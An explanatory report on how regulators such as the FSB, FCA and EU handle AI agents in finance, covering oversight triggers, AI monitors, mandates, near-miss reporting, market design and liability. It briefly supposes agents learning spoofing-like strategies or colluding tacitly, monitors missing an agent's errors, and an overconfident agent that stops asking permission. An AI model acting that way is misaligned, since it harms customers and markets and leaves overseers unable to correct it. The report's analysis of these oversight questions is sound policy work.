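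The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version, published on 15 October. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason like humans. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) adds that, in the FSB's view, an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or instructions. A trigger that suited the agent before such a change may therefore be too loose afterwards.

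People can't watch every action of a busy agent, so the FSB accepts that another AI system may have to do the monitoring while people remain accountable. The payments agent described earlier gets 50 of its 10,000 daily actions wrong. A monitor that flags 90% of the wrong actions and 1% of the right ones would flag about 145 actions a day, including 45 of the mistakes. At two minutes each, one person could check them all in under five hours. A random sample of 145 actions would contain less than one mistake on average. But the monitor may miss mistakes for the same reasons the agent made them, especially if both use the same LLM, so somebody must also check some of the actions it didn't flag.

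The FSB's practices are voluntary, and it describes them as a menu. They are still likely to influence supervisors, according to Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*. In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large banks and securities firms, argued against turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. Voluntary practices don't change the choice facing the two banks in the earlier example, because a bank that adopts an expensive check alone can still lose customers to one that doesn't.

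### A manager who must answer

Under Britain's senior managers regime, which is binding on firms, each senior manager at a bank has a written list of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can penalise the manager only if it proves that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

Regulators can use the regime to penalise managers who trusted a supplier too readily. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and some customers had trouble using their accounts for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure the supplier running the system was ready.

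The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) applies the same principle to agents. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks and remain responsible even if a supplier provides the agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. A firm must show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have and which controls it would need in a crisis. The FCA can fine firms that break the rules, ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute.

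It is less clear what counts as reasonable when nobody can explain the system. Suppose a manager tests an agent thoroughly, limits its trades and hires outside experts, but the agent still loses £40 million in an untested situation. If those steps were reasonable, the regulator can penalise the firm but not the manager. If the regulator decides that using an unexplained system was unreasonable, managers may refuse to approve many useful systems. When the FCA launched the Mills Review, it asked whether the regime was still fit for purpose, according to Ropes & Gray's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*.

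The FCA's guidance of 19 October 2026 uses 20 short case studies to show good and poor practice. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), it creates no new expectations, but a firm should be able to say who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them. Some firms had deployed AI before setting clear arrangements for governing it. Staff had no clear way to report problems or challenge a decision, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. By contrast, one firm had an independent ethics panel review each proposed use before deployment, according to The Paypers.

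### Which agent acted, and for whom?

The law firm Freshfields (2026) sees the shift from assistance to delegation as the central insight of the Mills Review. A customer who asks an AI system for advice still makes the decision, but one who delegates may learn of it only afterwards. If the decision turns out badly, somebody has to establish which agent acted, for whom and within what limits.

A customer might let an AI agent on her phone pay household bills of up to £200 each. If that agent passed a plumber's bill to a second agent, which paid £260, the bank would see only a payment from her account unless it had a record of what the agents did. A useful record would identify both agents and their versions, state the £200 limit and show what each agent received and sent. The bank could then find out whether the first agent failed to pass on the limit or the second failed to apply it, withdraw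 the faulty agent's access and decide who should compensate the customer.

The bank can also check the agent's authority before making a payment. The customer digitally signs a statement of what the agent may do, and the bank rejects anything outside it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in September 2025, calls these signed statements "mandates". The check is useless if the customer gives the agent her password, because the bank then can't tell which of them is acting. The check also achieves little if the mandate is vague, since permission to "keep my savings somewhere sensible" covers almost anything.

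The FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise an AI agent and what the customer has allowed it to do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. The regulator plans to work with the industry, other regulators and AI companies on a common framework for agents' identity and authority.

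Such records mainly help people correct an agent's actions and hold someone accountable for them. They don't show what the agent will do next. Detailed logs also reveal much about a household's finances, so firms would have to protect them.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss is a failure that does no harm because something else catches it. For example, a payment limit might stop an agent from sending £5 million to the wrong account.

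Suppose 40 banks each have five near misses a year, and there is one serious loss for every 200 near misses. The industry then has one serious loss a year, but a typical bank has one only every 40 years. Each bank may think its own five near misses are bad luck, while a regulator that sees all 200 might notice that most involve the same model.

The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. According to Legal 500, Rusu said in her October speech that near-miss reporting for AI agents was a regulatory priority and was becoming a national security priority. Such reporting could help firms predict failures as well as correct them.

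A bank may be reluctant to report its mistakes to an authority that can fine it. US aviation addressed this in 1976 by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect their reports and remove the names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. A financial version would also need a clear definition of a "significant" incident, because an AI agent might hit its limits a thousand times a day for harmless reasons.

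### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Lenders that use them will have to ensure that people can oversee and override them, and the systems will have to keep automatic logs. Developers will have to manage the systems' risks and use suitable data. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, which could help borrowers who are refused credit.

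The EU AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include trading systems or agents that manage a bank's cash. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the Act had created uncertainty about how the EU would treat AI agents in finance. The EU's older rules on algorithmic trading still apply, including those on kill switches and on identifying the algorithm behind each order.

In the United States, the binding rules mostly predate AI agents. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse a loan, and brokers must have automatic limits on their orders. Federal guidance on models does not cover AI agents, and the OCC's November framework for examiners adds no requirements. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software to influence customers, but withdrew it in June 2025. The country has no close equivalent of Britain's senior managers regime.

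| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | Ability it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| FSB's 12 practices | Advice | All four, at firms that follow them |
| Senior managers regime | Binding in Britain | Hold someone answerable |
| FCA's October guidance | Advice on following binding rules | Correct, hold someone answerable |
| Framework for agents' identity and authority | Planned in Britain | Correct, hold someone answerable |
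| Near-miss reporting | Announced in Britain | Predict, correct |
| AI Act's credit-scoring duties | Binding in the EU from December 2027 | Correct, hold someone answerable |
| OCC framework for agents | Advice to US examiners | Predict, correct |

### Separate markets for people

Duties on firms can't prevent every crash, because agents that each work properly can still cause one together. Brunnermeier therefore proposes separate markets, one for fast, AI-dominated trading and another for slow, simple orders. If the AI market failed, people could keep trading in the other. The separation would mainly help authorities stop AI systems, because they could shut the AI market without ending all trading. It would also help human traders keep their skills.

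Separating the AI and human markets would reduce liquidity in the human one. In the kill-switch example, buy orders totalled £10 million for each 1% fall in price, and algorithms placed £8 million of them. If the algorithms move to the AI market, a £1 million sale in the human market lowers the price by 0.5% instead of 0.1%, and the seller loses about £2,500 instead of £500. Brunnermeier argues that less sophisticated traders might stop trading altogether if the markets aren't separated, so some of that liquidity might disappear anyway.

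A pension fund would still have little reason to pay an extra £2,000 for a fallback that everyone else could use. If most funds chose the AI market on ordinary days, the human market might have few traders when the funds needed it. Regulators could require large funds and market makers to make some of their trades there, but customers would pay the extra cost.

Firms could also get around the separation by having people enter orders that an AI system had chosen. The exchange could limit how many orders each person sent, but it couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had chosen them. Trading would also link prices in the two markets. If a share fell to £9 in the AI market and still cost £10 in the human one, traders would buy it in the AI market and sell it in the human market until the human price fell too.

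The Flash Crash of 2010 offers some evidence that a slow market can protect the people who stay in it, but not those who go on selling elsewhere. When prices moved too far, the New York Stock Exchange's rules switched some shares to slower, partly manual trading. Other exchanges kept trading at full speed, so investors could still sell there, sometimes at absurd prices.

### Auctions at intervals

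Most exchanges match orders continuously, so a program that is a millionth of a second faster than its rivals can trade first. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short time, such as one second, and then fills as many as it can at a single price.

Suppose three buyers send orders during one second. The first wants 300 shares at up to £10.04 each, the second wants 200 at up to £10.01, and the third wants 400 at up to £10.00. One seller offers 200 shares for at least £9.98 each, another offers 300 for at least £10.01, and a third offers 300 for at least £10.03.

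| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| £10.01 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| £10.02 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| £10.03 | 300 | 800 | 300 |

The exchange picks £10.01 because that price lets the most shares trade. The buyer who would have paid £10.04 pays £10.01, and the seller who would have accepted £9.98 receives £10.01. It makes no difference who sent an order first.

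The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed such auctions in 2015 to end the race for speed. Suppose news raises the value of a share from £10.01 to £10.11 while a market maker is still offering 1,000 shares at the old price. In continuous trading, the fastest program buys them all and gains £100. In an auction, the market maker has more time to withdraw the offer. If it doesn't, several programs bid against one another and push the price close to £10.11. Market makers therefore lose less to faster rivals and can offer everyone better prices.

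Brunnermeier suggests the auctions for a different reason, to make collusion harder. In the earlier example of two traders, one gained £22.50 by placing a larger order than usual, then lost £40 when the other retaliated. If auctions at random times and less detailed public data hid the larger order half the time, the expected loss would fall to £20. The trader would then profit on average from placing the larger order, and the collusion would probably collapse. The auctions would do less about programs that trade too cautiously because of bad luck in training, since those programs don't monitor rivals in order to punish them.

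Auctions make traders wait, and during the wait a market maker that has just bought shares may be unable to offset the risk on another exchange. Traders who dislike waiting can go to an exchange that still trades continuously. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

Auctions would let officials see every order that went into a price, but not why the agents placed those orders. People would also have no time to react between one-second auctions, of which there would be 23,400 in a normal US trading day. Agents that sell whenever the price falls could still cause a crash over a series of auctions.

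### Requiring different designs

Brunnermeier also suggests requiring variety in the design of AI traders. For example, an authority might cap the share of a market's trading that relies on any one model.

In the earlier herding example, 100 funds that shared a model all sold by mistake on one day in twenty. If the funds divide equally among four such models with independent errors, all 100 sell by mistake on only one day in 160,000, but at least 25 do so on about 19% of days. The rule would replace occasional large shocks with more frequent, smaller ones.

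Models from four companies might still make the same mistakes if they had learned from similar data. An authority could check for this by giving every firm's system the same imaginary news and comparing the orders the systems place. A rule that spread firms across different models would force some to use a model they thought was worse, and supervisors would have more models to examine.

Variety could also make a market more stable but harder to predict. In Anand and colleagues' study, for example, LLM investors avoided the needless runs seen among Q-learning investors, but their behavior was sometimes harder to predict. An authority might have to choose between a market it could forecast and one that crashed less often.

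### Liability without intent

Whether a trade is legal often depends on what the trader intended. The US ban on spoofing applies only if the trader intended to cancel the order. In the case against Sarao, the government could point to emails in which he asked a programmer for particular features. An AI system might learn a similar strategy without anyone asking for it. EU and British rules on market manipulation already cover some misleading trades even if no one meant to mislead. But laws against cartels generally require agreement or contact, so they usually don't cover tacit collusion.

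Brunnermeier suggests the law could hold a firm liable for the outcome and make it prove that its system did not collude. The firm would then be answerable even if nobody could explain its AI, and firms would have a reason to avoid systems they could not defend.

Many innocent firms could also be unable to defend their systems. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 firms use agents that collude. A statistical test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other firms would flag 18 guilty firms and 49 innocent ones. A milder rule could require the flagged firms to change their systems or return excess profits, without a finding of wrongdoing. But the authority would still have to estimate what the firms would have earned in a competitive market, and economists could disagree about that for years.

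### A stronger model for the supervisor

Brunnermeier recommends that the supervisor have a more capable model than the firms, but this would help less if officials couldn't understand that model either. Officials could partly address this problem by using the model to search for failures that people can check. For example, the model might find that a bank's agent exceeds its spending limit whenever two payments arrive in the same second. Officials could rerun the case and see the breach, even if they didn't understand how the model found it. If the search finds nothing, officials have no such case to rerun, so the result is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

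Brunnermeier's rule would delay useful products whenever the supervisor fell behind, and it would be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download from abroad. Project Noor, which the BIS runs with authorities in Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia, is more modest. The FSB describes it as a prototype that will help supervisors see which factors influenced a bank's model and how sensitive its decisions are to change. Supervisors would then be better able to predict a model's behaviour without having to own a better model themselves.

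### Agents that treat their goal as incomplete

Brunnermeier argues that control must ultimately come from within AI systems, through goals deliberately left incomplete. Since 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues have studied the related idea that a system unsure of what its owner wants has a reason to ask, and to let its owner switch it off.

Suppose an agent thinks a trade has a 60% chance of being what the bank wants, which would make it worth £1 million, and a 40% chance of conflicting with something the bank never thought to mention, which would cost £2 million. Trading without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × £1 million − 0.4 × £2 million, or −£200,000. If the agent first asks someone who knows what the bank wants, the trade goes ahead only if it is a good one, so the expected value is £600,000.

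This works only if the agent is suitably unsure and the person can tell a good trade from a bad one. If the agent is 99% sure, asking gains the bank only £20,000 on average, and even a short delay could cost more than that. An overconfident agent will therefore stop asking. If the person approves everything, asking is no better than trading without permission.

The approach protects people's ability to stop and correct an agent, and it could catch harm that no written rule covers. But most of the evidence comes from mathematical models in which the system calculates its own uncertainty. An LLM agent may say it is unsure without calculating this, so a bank would still need fixed limits.

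### Does finance need rules for AI agents?

British regulators have mostly relied on technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever tools a firm uses. An unsuitable loan does the customer the same harm whether a clerk, a scorecard or an AI agent approved it. A rule about AI agents would have to define them, and firms could design products to fall just outside the definition. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA believes its existing framework already provides the foundation for using AI responsibly. In October 2026, Rathi told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the FCA was not asking for new powers over AI for now.

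In January, the committee had criticised the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA for taking a "wait-and-see approach". It was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*. However, the MPs mainly asked for practical guidance, stress tests involving AI and oversight of critical suppliers, which were compatible with keeping the existing rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the FCA's October guidance grew out of one of the committee's recommendations.

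The Bank of England's first response was to do research. In April Breeden told the committee about the Bank's tests for herding, and by June she was asking whether markets might need new emergency controls. Bailey's later position was that understanding and testing must come before any formal regulation. This is a reasonable way to avoid writing a bad rule, but it is less reassuring if firms give AI agents much more authority before the tests are finished.

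Technology-neutral rules also apply only to activities that Parliament has chosen to regulate. Rathi acknowledged that AI tools offering general information, rather than a recommendation to an individual, fall outside financial regulation. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse after acting on such a tool's advice, according to The Paypers. In November the FCA warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers would not exempt them if their agents offered regulated services. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain the same day. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times since its US launch in September.

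Britain made an exception to technology-neutral regulation for algorithmic trading because general duties didn't specify which orders to label or when to raise an alarm. There is a strong case for similar rules on AI agents' identity and records. Two banks could both meet a duty to take reasonable steps, yet have systems that don't recognise the same mandate or keep records that the other can't read. But the existing duties seem adequate for holding a bank accountable to its customers for what its agent does.

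The market designs would need new rules too, because no single firm can create a varied market or move all trading into auctions. There is less evidence for these designs, so an authority could try them on a few companies' shares first. US regulators tested a different change this way from 2016 to 2018. They raised the minimum price step from one cent to five for about 1,200 smaller companies' shares and compared them with similar shares that kept the one-cent step. Trading costs rose for many investors, and the regulators let the experiment end.
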